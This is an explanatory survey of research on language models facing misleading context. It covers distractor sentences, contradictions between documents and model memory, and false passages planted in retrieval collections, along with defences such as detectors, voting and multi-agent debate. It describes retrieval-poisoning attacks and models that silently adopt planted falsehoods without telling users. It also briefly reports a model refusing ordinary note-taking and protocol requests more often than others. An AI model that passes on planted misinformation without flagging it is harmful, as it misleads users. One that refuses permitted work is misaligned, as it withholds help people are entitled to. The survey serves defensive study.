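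*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) describes a simpler experiment in which Llama-2-7B, a small model, read two short chains of facts with made-up names. A chain might place a species in a genus and that genus in a family. Adding the second chain halved the probability of the correct answer, about what random choice between the two endings would produce.

### Tests on the models of 2025 and 2026

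Nobody appears to have published AddSent or AddDoc scores for the leading models of 2026. The recent AddSent results come from small models such as the ELECTRA versions that Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained. However, a newer test uses Bhuiya and colleagues' paragraphs.

In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave 300 of these altered questions to DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. On average, the three models answered 87.8% correctly, compared with 81.2% of 300 ordinary HotpotQA questions. The two samples contain different questions, so the fake paragraphs may still have lowered accuracy, but by no more than about 12 points, because the models got only about 12% of the altered questions wrong.

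Tao and colleagues then tested whether the models needed the documents. They deleted the evidence for one step at a time from questions that a model had answered correctly, and measured

necessity rate = share of deletions after which the model no longer gives the correct answer

The rate was 16.6% on ordinary HotpotQA and 48.9% on Bhuiya and colleagues' version, but it should have been close to 100% if the models had been combining the facts as intended. Deleting unrelated text of similar length made little difference. The models must often have found the answer in some other way, such as by having memorized it or by using another passage. A model that has memorized how many seats the Colisée has is unlikely to be misled by a paragraph about the Maple Leaf Arena.

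Tao and colleagues rebuilt 790 questions from MuSiQue, another multi-hop dataset, using invented names so that models could not answer from memory. They also added complete chains of facts that lead to wrong answers. In one example, Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript displayed at the Harbor Museum, and Hale's nephew wrote one displayed at the West Museum. The answer to a question about the son's manuscript depends on the single word "son", much as the question about the Maineiacs depended on one word.

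The necessity rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, and accuracy fell from an average of 87.4% to between 68.5% and 83.5%, depending on the model. About two-thirds of the wrong answers were exactly the lures at the ends of the planned chains, so the models followed a wrong chain on roughly one in nine to one in five questions. Older models did much worse. GPT-4o lost 44.8 points on a subset of these questions, more than twice the loss of any of the three newer models.

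The wrong chains account for only part of that fall, since the questions also had new names and reworded evidence. Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, measured the two effects separately with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's F1 was 74.0 when it was given only the paragraphs needed for each MuSiQue question, and 62.0 when the facts in those paragraphs were replaced with invented ones. Adding wrong chains that branched off at each step lowered it to 57.3. Their main comparison gives a score of 53.9 for the same model, which would put the drop from the wrong chains at about 8 points instead of 5. Either way, the score fell more when the model could not use familiar facts than when wrong chains were added.

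Large amounts of unhelpful text can also cause errors, even when none of it is designed to mislead. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested two models on questions requiring two to five linked look-ups, first with clean evidence and then with the evidence buried in noise. Based on the counts for each number of look-ups, accuracy fell from 83 to 79% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 85 to 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With about 120 answers per condition, chance could easily explain GPT-5.6-sol's drop but not Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

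### Have the models seen the tests?

Current models have probably seen at least some of these questions. SQuAD, HotpotQA and the altered versions by Jia and Liang, Jiang and Bansal, and Bhuiya and colleagues are all public, and developers collect huge amounts of training text from the web. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) presents direct evidence that, more generally, test sets end up in training data. Across 20 benchmarks, some base models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for those examples substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking.

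*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) summarises a controlled experiment in which researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch with and without test material from four datasets, including SQuAD. Adding the test material raised the model's scores on all four.

Leaked questions are a particular problem for tests with compatible distractors. AddSent and AddDoc keep the original answer, so a model that has memorized the original question and answer can answer correctly even if it has never seen the altered paragraph. The original questions come from SQuAD and HotpotQA, which have been online since 2016 and 2018 respectively.

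Models may also have been trained on distractors of the same kind. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes training on 6,000 examples from HotpotQA and similar datasets, with added passages that share names or relations with the correct chain but lead to a wrong conclusion. Such training may teach a model to check every detail, or only to recognise distractors written in this way, as happened when BiDAF was trained on AddSent examples.

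A high score on the public versions of these attacks is therefore weak evidence that a current model reads carefully. A low score is more informative, since neither memory nor practice should make a model worse. For a high score to be as informative, a tester has to replace the names and facts with new ones, as Tao and colleagues did, and check that the model fails when the evidence is missing.

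## What do models do when a context contradicts what they know?

AddSent and AddDoc left the correct answer in the text, so a careful reader could still find it. Tests of knowledge conflict replace that answer or add one that contradicts it. When Longpre and colleagues changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage on the First World War and asked whom the United States fought, the model still answered "Germany", which is historically correct but contradicts the passage.

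### Two standards for a right answer

*SCOPE* (2025), which presents a way to make models keep to their sources, distinguishes *faithful* answers, which accurately reflect the context, from *factual* ones, which agree with the world. "Germany" is factual but unfaithful to the altered passage, "Taiwan" is faithful but false, and "Peru" would be neither faithful nor factual.

Faithfulness is the right standard when the user wants to know what a document says. A tenant who asks about the notice period in a lease needs the period in that lease, even if most leases have a different one. The same goes for summaries, questions about a novel, and documents newer than the model's training data. *Thomson* (2026) applies the standard to legal work, where a model should point out contradictions between documents and abstain if the case materials are incomplete.

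Factual accuracy matters more when someone asks about the world and the system fetches the text itself, since the user didn't choose the document and may never see it. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) mentions that Google's AI-written search summaries advised people to put glue on pizza. The search had presumably found a satirical or mistaken page, and a summary can be perfectly faithful to such a page while giving false advice.

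The two standards also differ when the context doesn't contain the answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) requires a faithful model to answer if the context is sufficient and abstain if it isn't, so a correct answer from memory counts as a failure. A person who just wants the fact would probably prefer the answer. A score on any of these tests is therefore hard to interpret unless you know which standard the test applies.

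### Entity substitution and the memorization ratio

Longpre and colleagues created contradictions by *entity substitution*, which replaces the answer to a question in a passage that contains it. A program uses language-processing software to label the answer as a person, date, number, organisation or place, and discards the question if the answer is none of these. It then picks a substitute, usually a random answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset, and replaces every mention of the original answer in the passage. For "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?", it might replace Saint Peter with the fashion designer Mary Quant. The model then answers from the altered passage, and only questions it had answered correctly from the original passage count.

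The substitution is crude but usually works. Human graders judged 84% of a sample of altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of unaltered passages. They identified the intended new answer in 82% of the altered passages, and the original answer in 91% of the unaltered ones.

Longpre and colleagues sort the model's answers into original, substituted and other, and define

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

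Suppose a model gives 30 original answers, 60 substituted answers and 10 others. Its ratio is 30 / (30 + 60), or 0.33. The 10 other answers don't count, so a model with 3 original answers, 6 substituted ones and 91 others would get the same ratio, although it had nearly stopped answering sensibly. Such answers were common in practice. Told by an altered passage that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", one model answered "the oiled bird". (It means "the crazy chicken".)

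A low ratio can also have two causes. The model may have disregarded its memory, or, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out, it may never have known the original answer. A correct answer from the original passage doesn't rule out the second cause, because that passage contained the answer.

This second cause probably explains much of the pattern in Longpre and colleagues' results. When they trained T5 on Natural Questions and tested it on altered passages, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had occurred in training, but only 1.5% on questions with unfamiliar answers. Larger models, which can store more, also returned the original answer more often. On familiar questions or answers, the ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

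Models also relied more on memory if the passages they trained on often lacked the answer, which makes sense because memory was then the only way to get those questions right. To reduce this reliance, Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, with the substitute as the correct answer. This lowered the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. It also raised exact match on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers from 32.9% to 40.0%, so the model had improved at reading passages in general.

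Training a model to accept substituted answers nearly solves the problem of faithfulness to the context, but it also teaches the model to make false statements, such as that the United States fought Taiwan. Longpre and colleagues recognised that it is sometimes useful for a model to resist a substitution. When they replaced a date or number with a name, the original model often returned the true answer, in at least 83% of cases on familiar material. They suggest that this gives some accidental protection against obvious misinformation. Training a model to accept any substitute could well remove that protection.

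### Several passages, and more convincing ones

Longpre and colleagues gave their models one passage at a time, but a search usually returns several. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) repeated the test with Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based system that generates its answer from up to 100 passages. When they altered the answer in every passage, the memorization ratio was 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, compared with the 27% that Longpre and colleagues had reported with one passage.

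The number of passages mattered mainly through its effect on training. A single retrieved passage contained the answer about half the time, but a set of 100 contained it nearly 90% of the time, so a model trained on 100 could learn to copy the answer from them. Such a model still had a ratio of only 1.5% when Chen and colleagues tested it on a single passage.

Memory seemed to matter again when the passages disagreed. On average, about 17 of the 100 passages for a Natural Questions item mentioned the answer. When Chen and colleagues altered half of these at random, the model gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. On TriviaQA the figures were 59% and 15%. They conclude that the model uses memory to break ties. That is plausible, but a random substitute may also fit its passage badly, and the model favored the original answer less when the alternatives were more realistic.

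The model also relied more on the passages that the retriever ranked highest. Altering a random quarter of the passages containing the answer changed the model's response in 8% of cases, but altering the highest-ranked quarter changed it in about 30%. A single false page can therefore have a large effect if it ranks well in the search.

The contradictions hardly affected the model's confidence. On Natural Questions, the probability it gave to the correct answer fell in only about half the cases, whether Chen and colleagues had altered a quarter of the relevant passages or all of them. They then trained a separate program to detect conflicts and abstain. It was 98.6% accurate on the substitutions it had trained on, but only 13.6% when the conflicting answers came from different readings of an ambiguous question. Like the models trained on AddSent, it had learned to recognise one way of constructing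 test examples.

Another weakness of entity substitution is that replacing a name leaves the rest of the passage pointing to the original. This matters more as models get better at reading. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a passage in which London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. A model that answers "Washington D.C." may be relying on the mention of the monument as well as its memory.

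Xie and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. They first asked the model under test a question without context and had it explain its answer. For example, its answer might be that the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is Demis Hassabis. They then chose another answer of the same type, such as Jeff Dean, and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. A second program checked that each passage supported its answer. Finally, they showed the model its own explanation as evidence and dropped the question if its answer changed, since the original answer was evidently not stable.

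In the test, the model chose one of the two answers or "uncertain". The table shows memorization ratios, in per cent, for questions from PopQA, a dataset about people, works and places.

| Passages that support the model's own answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 of 3 | 30.0 | 50.3 | 21.6 |
| 1 of 2 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| 2 of 4 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 62.9 |
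| 2 of 3 | 86.2 | 91.0 | 72.9 |
| 2 of 2 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.0 |

When all the evidence contradicted them, the models almost always gave up their own answers. When one passage supported each answer, GPT-4 kept its own about two times in three, and four times in five for questions about the most popular subjects. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The label fits GPT-4 better than ChatGPT, which slightly favored the opposing answer under the same conditions. ChatGPT kept its own answer 43.0% of the time, up from 3.7% when all the evidence contradicted it. A model with no preference would keep its answer 50% of the time when given both passages, so the increase mostly shows that ChatGPT used both.

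The order of the passages could affect a model's answer more than its memory did. Llama-2-7B kept its own answer 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first and 82.8% when it came last, while GPT-4's rate changed by less than two percentage points.

None of these ratios measures accuracy, because the model's own answer was often wrong. GPT-4 answered only 50.8% of the PopQA questions correctly from memory. For example, it might answer that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The Cardinal*, and the opposing passage would then name the actual producer, Otto Preminger. A user would want the model to change its answer in that case.

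The table suggests that models follow the majority, but repeating the same assertion doesn't work in the same way. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) proved that the effect of repeating a false assertion in a prompt approaches a limit that depends on the question. Their proof applies to a common type of language model under idealised conditions, such as unlimited input length. Some answers change almost at once, while others never change however often the assertion appears. Xie and colleagues' passages differed in wording and detail, which may be why adding more of them kept having an effect.

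### How false is the statement, and how sure is the model?

A model can do well on a test by ignoring its context if every document is false, or by copying blindly if every document is correct. ClashEval includes both correct and false documents and scores factual accuracy. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 1,294 questions from web pages about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They asked each model every question without a document, with the correct document, and with altered versions of it.

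The alterations ranged from slight to absurd. For drug doses, news and sports records, Wu and colleagues multiplied the correct number by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. A name like Bob Green became Rob Greene, then the invented Bilgorn Grevalle, and finally Blob Lawnface. The table shows what each model did, as a percentage of cases, when only its memory or only the document was right. In the remaining cases, the model gave some other answer.

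| Model | Only memory right: keeps its answer | Only memory right: follows document | Only document right: follows document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 79.3 |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o were about equally willing to accept a correction, but GPT-4o accepted a false value nearly twice as often. So a model can be better at resisting false documents without rejecting more true ones. General ability wasn't a reliable guide to this resistance, since GPT-4o led a popular ranking of chat models at the time.

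Models adopted a document's value less often the further it was from the truth. For example, GPT-4o's answer from memory for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine was 20 mg, while the correct answer was 30 mg. It still answered 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300, but answered 45 when the document gave 45. Models thus tended to reject the errors that a reader would also be likely to notice and to adopt the more plausible ones.

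Models were also more likely to follow the document when they were less sure of their own answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its answer without a document. For each ten-point rise in that probability, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject, which is a fairly weak effect for something that ought to decide which answer the model gives.

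Wu and colleagues tried a simple correction that compares the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document and keeps the answer with the higher confidence. Because models are nearly always confident when given a document, the correction compares each score's rank among scores of the same kind. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also rejected correct documents about four times as often.

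The value of that trade depends on how often the documents are wrong. ClashEval contains far more errors than an ordinary search would return. If only one document in a hundred were false, a model that always copied from the documents would rarely copy an error, and making it rely less on them would probably do more harm than good. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues in its subtitle that knowledge conflicts need "a prior, not a rule". The earlier proposals it reviews include a model that gives both the answer from the context and the answer from memory, and one that relies less on the context the more confident it is in its own answer.

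GPT-4 also followed documents less often when instructed to use its own judgment than when instructed to adhere strictly to the text. Developers can therefore influence whether a model relies on the text or its own judgment, but many prompts don't specify which it should use.

### What newer models do, and whether they tell the user

More recent models still repeat false statements from their context. Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on facts about 2,135 public companies. They made each misleading context by taking the Wikipedia summary of a similar company and replacing its name with that of the company in question. The passage stayed consistent because all its facts described the same company. Models often copied the false facts and could do worse than with no context at all. Larger models were more resistant,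 and irrelevant text did less harm than false text.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, also test whether the model tells the user about the conflict, which earlier tests had mostly left out. They took difficult multiple-choice questions in health, psychology and economics, and kept only those that each of their five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model chose the most tempting wrong answer to each question, and another, which wasn't told that the answer was wrong, wrote a document supporting it. In the first experiment, the document was a short encyclopedia-style article with references. The model under test read it, gave a justification of two to four sentences and chose an answer.

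On these questions, the models chose the document's false answer most of the time, even though they had shown they knew the right one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often, while Gemini 3.5 Flash was closer to the two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models rejected the false answers much more often on FaithEval, an older test whose passages contradict common knowledge more openly. FaithEval's own answer key follows the passage, so it would mark these rejections as wrong, although they count as correct here.

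Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses mentioned it. GPT-5.4 did so most often. Luo and colleagues distinguish two ways of giving the false answer. In *silent adoption*, the more common one, the model follows the document without mentioning the conflict. In *flagged adoption*, most visible in Gemini and Qwen, the model mentions the conflict but still follows the document.

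Silent adoption is worse than flagged adoption, whether the user wants to know what the document says or what is true. Both give a false answer, but flagging the conflict gives a user who wants the truth a reason to check. A user who wants to know what the document says would also benefit from hearing that it is probably wrong. Mentions of the conflict were more common in the intermediate reasoning of Gemini and the two open-weight models than in their justifications, and chat products often hide that reasoning.

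Models that flagged a conflict were much more likely to keep their own answer. But getting them to flag more conflicts might not make them more accurate, because flagging may be a result of rejecting the document rather than a cause.

Luo and colleagues then used the documents in more realistic requests. One document described a young man with a stab wound to the chest whose symptoms call for draining fluid from around the heart, but it recommended draining the space around the lungs. The user asked for help using this text to expand personal study notes in the low-stakes version and to update an emergency department's protocol in the high-stakes version.

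Of the two most resistant models, Claude Sonnet 5 refused such requests more often than any other model, whereas GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the claim. Only these two complied less when the stakes were high. Each of the five models flagged the claim about as often when the stakes were high as when they were low.

Plausibility had a much larger effect. Models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. This matches ClashEval's finding about distance from the truth, but the evidence is somewhat circular because the same five models rated the documents' plausibility, rather than doctors or economists. The models also received no general instructions, so it is unclear how much asking them to point out errors would have helped.

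If the task makes clear that the model should report the content of the input, conflicts with memory may matter very little. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models turn short factual records about Czech and Slovak subjects, some deliberately falsified, into prose. On a five-point scale of faithfulness, the texts based on false records scored only 0.05 points lower than those based on true ones. The difference was smaller than the researchers had expected, and they found that a less suitable judge model would have exaggerated it.

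### Documents that contradict each other

A context can also contradict itself. For *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,781 examples of six kinds. Three kinds have a single right answer. In the *misinformation* examples, some of the evidence is false. In the *temporal* ones, statements hold at different times, and in the *inferential* ones, the evidence leads to different conclusions because of an added statement or a faulty step. The other three kinds call for a balanced summary, for instance of opposing political views.

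The table shows the percentage accuracy of five of the seven models. The last column shows faithfulness on the misinformation examples, which is the share of claims in the response that the supplied evidence supports.

| Model | Inferential | Temporal | Misinformation | Faithfulness on misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 61.5 | 83.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 44.3 | 61.9 | 54.6 | 81.7 |
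| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4 | 65.7 | 38.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.1 | 64.5 | 51.4 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8 | 19.5 | 27.5 | 68.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest faithfulness on misinformation and the second-lowest accuracy. When the evidence includes a falsehood, a response can be almost entirely faithful to the evidence and still be wrong, so faithfulness alone isn't enough to determine how a model should respond.

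The three accuracy scores measure different abilities. A model can use dates to settle a temporal conflict, as with the mayors of Brackwell, but may need outside knowledge to resolve misinformation. GPT-5 may lead on misinformation partly because it wrote some of the false evidence. The inferential examples include clinical cases and logic problems, which are hard even without a contradiction, so not all of those errors can come from the conflict.

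On the summarising tasks, all seven models gave too much weight to the first piece of evidence. Yang and colleagues estimated how much each piece raised the probability of the model's response. In examples about different people or things with the same name, the first piece accounted for 69% of the total for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with an even share of about a third. Llama-2-7B had favoured the last passage in Xie and colleagues' test, which suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the model or the task.

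Models seem to represent the contradiction at least partly, even when they answer wrongly. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B that could distinguish contradictory from consistent evidence quite reliably for most kinds of conflict. Shifting that activity towards the average recorded when the model read each piece of evidence separately raised accuracy on the temporal examples from 19.5% to 38.7%.

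Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a similar way to control whether a model relies on context or memory. Shifting the model's activity along a single direction made it favour one or the other, and a direction learned from simple factual conflicts also worked on tasks with retrieved documents. Earlier attempts to control the choice through individual components were less dependable. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), components that promote the context can switch to promoting memory after a slight change in the degree of conflict. A single direction may be easier to use, but it changes how much the model relies on its context in general and doesn't indicate whether a particular document is true.

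## What happens when false documents are planted among retrieved ones?

Tests of knowledge conflict place a false passage directly in the model's context. A system that searches for its own context has a whole collection to choose from. A false document in that collection causes an error only if the search returns it and the model then adopts its answer:

P(model gives the planted answer) ≈ P(search returns the document) × P(model adopts its answer, once returned)

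Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering*, mention a real case in which vandals altered Donald Trump's Wikipedia page and Apple's assistant Siri showed the result to its users.

### False copies among a million passages

Pan, Kan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, measured both steps on a collection of one million Wikipedia passages. They added false versions of the roughly 2,000 passages on which SQuAD's development questions are based, and left the originals in place. Crowdworkers wrote one false version of each passage, changing details such as dates, places and outcomes but keeping the text fluent. A language model wrote many more. For each question, a search picked five passages, and another model, trained on SQuAD, answered from them.

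The table shows results for the strongest of the five answering models, DeBERTa-V3, a successor to BERT. "False answer found" is the percentage of questions for which at least one of the five passages contained a made-up answer.

| False passages added | Keyword search: false answer found | Keyword search: exact match | Neural search: false answer found | Neural search: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
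| None | – | 62.3 | – | 67.5 |
| About 2,000, written by people | 44.6 | 58.2 | 43.7 | 59.0 |
| About 40,000, written by people and a model | 53.5 | 48.1 | 55.1 | 45.5 |
| About 10,000, aimed at the test questions | 72.9 | 29.5 | 74.6 | 28.9 |

The crowdworkers' passages made up only 0.2% of the collection, but both searches returned a false answer for almost half the questions. A false copy repeats most of the original, so it matches a question about as well as the original does. With the keyword search, the crowdworkers' passages lowered the model's score by only four points, probably because a false answer ranked first for 7% of the questions. When the false passages targeted the questions, one ranked first for 47% of them, and the model lost more than half of its correct answers.

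The neural search, which compares texts by their vectors, outperformed the keyword search on the clean collection but lost its advantage once the false passages were added. Pan and colleagues suggest that a search better at finding relevant text is also better at finding false text that looks relevant.

In a separate test of 500 questions, crowdworkers did about as badly as the models when they read the true passage together with three false versions of it. When the false versions replaced three unrelated passages, people's exact match fell from 86.6 to 69.1, and DeBERTa-V3's from 87.3 to 75.0. AddOneSent's sentences, which were compatible with the true passage, had barely affected people. Here the passages contradicted each other, so a careful reader without outside knowledge could only guess which one was true.

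### Can a model learn to detect false documents?

In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) set the share of false documents among the five retrieved for each question from Natural Questions. They made the false documents by entity substitution, as Longpre and colleagues had done, and then trained a detector to spot them.

The detector is a small addition to Fusion-in-Decoder, which first processes each document separately, together with the question. An extra layer labels each document as original or altered, and the whole network trains on both tasks at once:

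total loss = answer loss + detection loss + contrastive loss

The contrastive loss compares the original and altered documents for the same question, to keep the detector from labeling every document original, since most are. GPT-3.5 has no such detector layer, so Hong and colleagues put the detector's predictions in its prompt. The table shows exact-match scores.

| Retrieved documents altered | Fusion-in-Decoder | With detector | GPT-3.5 | With detector's verdicts |
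|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.2 | 53.2 | 56.3 |
| 15% | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 49.2 |
| 25% | 40.0 | 45.6 | 37.8 | 41.6 |
| 35% | 30.6 | 36.4 | 24.2 | 28.6 |

Without any documents, GPT-3.5 scored 36.8. Retrieval therefore hardly helped when a quarter of the documents were false, and when 35% were false, GPT-3.5 scored lower with the documents than without them, even when the detector was used.

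Many retrieved documents don't mention an answer, so altering 35% of them can leave more false documents than true ones. In a sample of 320 that Hong and colleagues examined, only 146 contained an alterable answer. If that sample is typical, altering 35% of all the documents leaves about 34 that support the true answer and 112 that support a false one. At 25% the two groups are nearly equal, and at 15% there are still about twice as many true documents as false ones. GPT-3.5's steepest losses therefore came when false documents clearly outnumbered true ones.

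When a quarter of the documents were false, about 96% of those the detector flagged really were altered, but it missed about a third of the altered ones. GPT-3.5 did about as well as random guessing on a second set of false documents, which GPT-4 had written. It flagged half of the altered ones, and when 25% of the documents were false, only 26% of its flags were correct.

Those GPT-4 documents also did more harm than the substitutions. When 35% of the retrieved documents were false, GPT-3.5 scored 16.0 with the GPT-4 documents and 22.7 with substitutions on the same questions. Hong and colleagues trained a new detector on similar documents, but it raised Fusion-in-Decoder's average score on Natural Questions by only 1.3 points, which could easily be chance with 256 questions. The gain on TriviaQA was larger, at 5.6 points. The detector had to be trained on both kinds of false document to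 handle both.

*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a classifier that tries to separate machine-written passages from human ones. Its score is the chance that it rates a random machine-written passage as more likely to be machine-written than a random human one, so guessing gives 50%. It scored 91 to 99.7% after training on passages from the same source as the test, but only 51 to 65% after training on other machine-written text. Even a perfect detector would not separate false passages from true ones, because machine-written text can be accurate and people also write falsehoods.

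The same researchers tried warning GPT-3.5 in the prompt that some passages might be misleading. Depending on the kind of false document, this raised exact match by 2.5 points, lowered it by 1.9 or left it unchanged.

### Looking for agreement

Another defence accepts that some documents will be false and looks for the answer that most of them support. In its simplest form, the system divides the retrieved passages into *k* groups, gets a separate answer from each group and takes a vote:

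final answer = the *a* that maximises the number of groups *i* with *a*ᵢ = *a*

In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, false documents lowered exact match from 37.1 to between 23.7 and 30.1. Splitting the passages into groups, having the model answer from each group separately, and taking a vote raised it to between 29.0 and 33.3, which recovered between a third and a half of the loss. Giving the model more passages at once had little effect or made results worse. Voting limits how many answers one false passage can affect, but it requires running the model once for every group.

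A vote among passages from the same search can fail because they may all come from the same altered page. Weller and colleagues therefore look for evidence elsewhere. For example, someone who changes Barack Obama's birthplace on his own Wikipedia page may leave it unchanged on his mother's page.

Their system first has a language model write about ten different questions that should have the same answer as the original. It searches for up to 100 passages for each, and then answers the original question from each new set. To decide which answers to trust, it counts the passages that contain them. The rule is

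confident if the answer appears in more than 5 different passages

If the original answer passes, the system keeps it. Otherwise it takes a vote among the new answers that pass.

One of their example questions is which river Ed Stafford was the first person known to walk along. In the altered page about Stafford, it is the Panthers River. When the question was reworded, the system retrieved the unaltered page about his book, *Walking the Amazon*, and answered correctly.

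Weller and colleagues took questions that the systems had answered correctly and altered between one and 100 of the Wikipedia pages retrieved for each. On Natural Questions, altering one page per question lowered Fusion-in-Decoder's exact match from 100 to about 50. The defence raised scores by up to 14 points on Natural Questions and up to 19 on TriviaQA. Even that largest gain, with 100 pages altered, only raised the score from 13.8 to 33.2, so most of the loss remained.

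Writing the extra questions costs about $0.0002 each time at the prices Weller and colleagues quote. The main expense is answering the question again from up to ten new sets of passages, although a single new question gave part of the benefit. The method also needs subjects that many pages mention, so Weller and colleagues expect it to work less well for obscure ones. It can't help if the search finds no true source.

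A larger problem is that the rule counts how often an answer appears but can't check whether it is true, so a false answer in six passages passes as easily as a true one. Suppose five sources are each wrong with probability *p*, independently, and all the wrong ones give the same answer. A majority vote is then wrong 6% of the time if *p* is 0.2, but 68% of the time if *p* is 0.6, which is worse than trusting one source at random. Real sources are often not independent either, so ten sites that copy one false report count as ten votes for it.

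### More than one right answer

Counting sources can also go wrong when no source is false. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, one document may give 1963, for the basketball player, and another 1956, for a professor of the same name. Both are right, but a system that picks the better-supported answer will drop one.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built a test called RAMDocs that combines this kind of ambiguity with misinformation and noise. Each of its 500 questions has one to three valid answers and comes with one to three documents for each valid answer, up to two documents with a false answer, and up to two that are irrelevant or of poor quality. In the Jordan example, a false document gives 1998. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

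On average, a question has 3.8 documents that support a valid answer and 1.7 that are false or useless. Although most of the documents are true, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, answered only 32.6% of the questions correctly when it received all the documents together. The strict scoring partly explains the low score, because a response that leaves out one of three valid answers is marked wrong.

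Wang and colleagues' own method gives each document to a separate instance of the same model. Each instance answers from its document alone. Another instance, the aggregator, reads all the answers, writes a combined answer and explains it. The others then read this and may revise what they said, so in round *t*

answer of instance *i* = *f*(question, document *i*, combined answer and explanation from round *t* − 1)

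The debate ends after three rounds, or earlier if the answers stop changing. Each document has its own instance, so the professor's birth year isn't overlooked when several other documents are about the basketball player.

The table compares this with giving one model all the documents. It includes the part of FaithEval in which documents conflict and only one answer is correct.

| Model | FaithEval: all together | FaithEval: debate | RAMDocs: all together | RAMDocs: debate |
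|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3 | 43.1 | 32.6 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 38.5 | 57.7 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0 | 38.5 | 25.0 | 28.0 |

Debate helped a lot on FaithEval but much less on RAMDocs, where Llama's gain could be due to chance. Much of the benefit on FaithEval came before any real debate, since Llama with the aggregator already scored 37.8 after one round and gained 5.3 points from two more.

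The method also requires much more computation. With five or six documents and three rounds, it runs the model up to about 20 times instead of once.

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues took 200 questions with two valid answers, each supported by one document, and added one to three documents that all promoted the same false answer. As the number of false documents rose, the score for a single model given all the documents fell by 46%. The same happened to an earlier method that groups the documents and checks them against the model's memory. Debate did better at every level, but its score also fell. This is not surprising, since the debating instances can draw only on the documents and their shared memory.

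All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how much accuracy a leading 2026 model would lose. A newer model would still face the same problem when most of the retrieved documents support a false answer, unless it could judge which sources to trust by something other than how many agree.

### Declining to answer

A system that can't tell which source is right can abstain, but it's hard to know when it should. Chen and colleagues' conflict detector worked almost perfectly on the substitutions it had trained on but failed on ambiguous questions. Weller and colleagues' count of the passages containing an answer might be a better signal. With one altered page per question, answers that appeared in more than five passages were correct about 65 percentage points more often than the rest. But a system that used this count to decide when to abstain would also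 withhold many correct answers about subjects that few pages mention.

Commercial chatbots now decline fewer questions. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks them about false claims in the news. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), most chatbots declined most questions about news and politics in 2024, but a year later they answered all of NewsGuard's prompts. Over the same period, the share of responses containing false information rose from 18% to 35%. Some of the increase probably comes from questions the chatbots would earlier have declined, but most had also gained web search, so the two effects are hard to separate.

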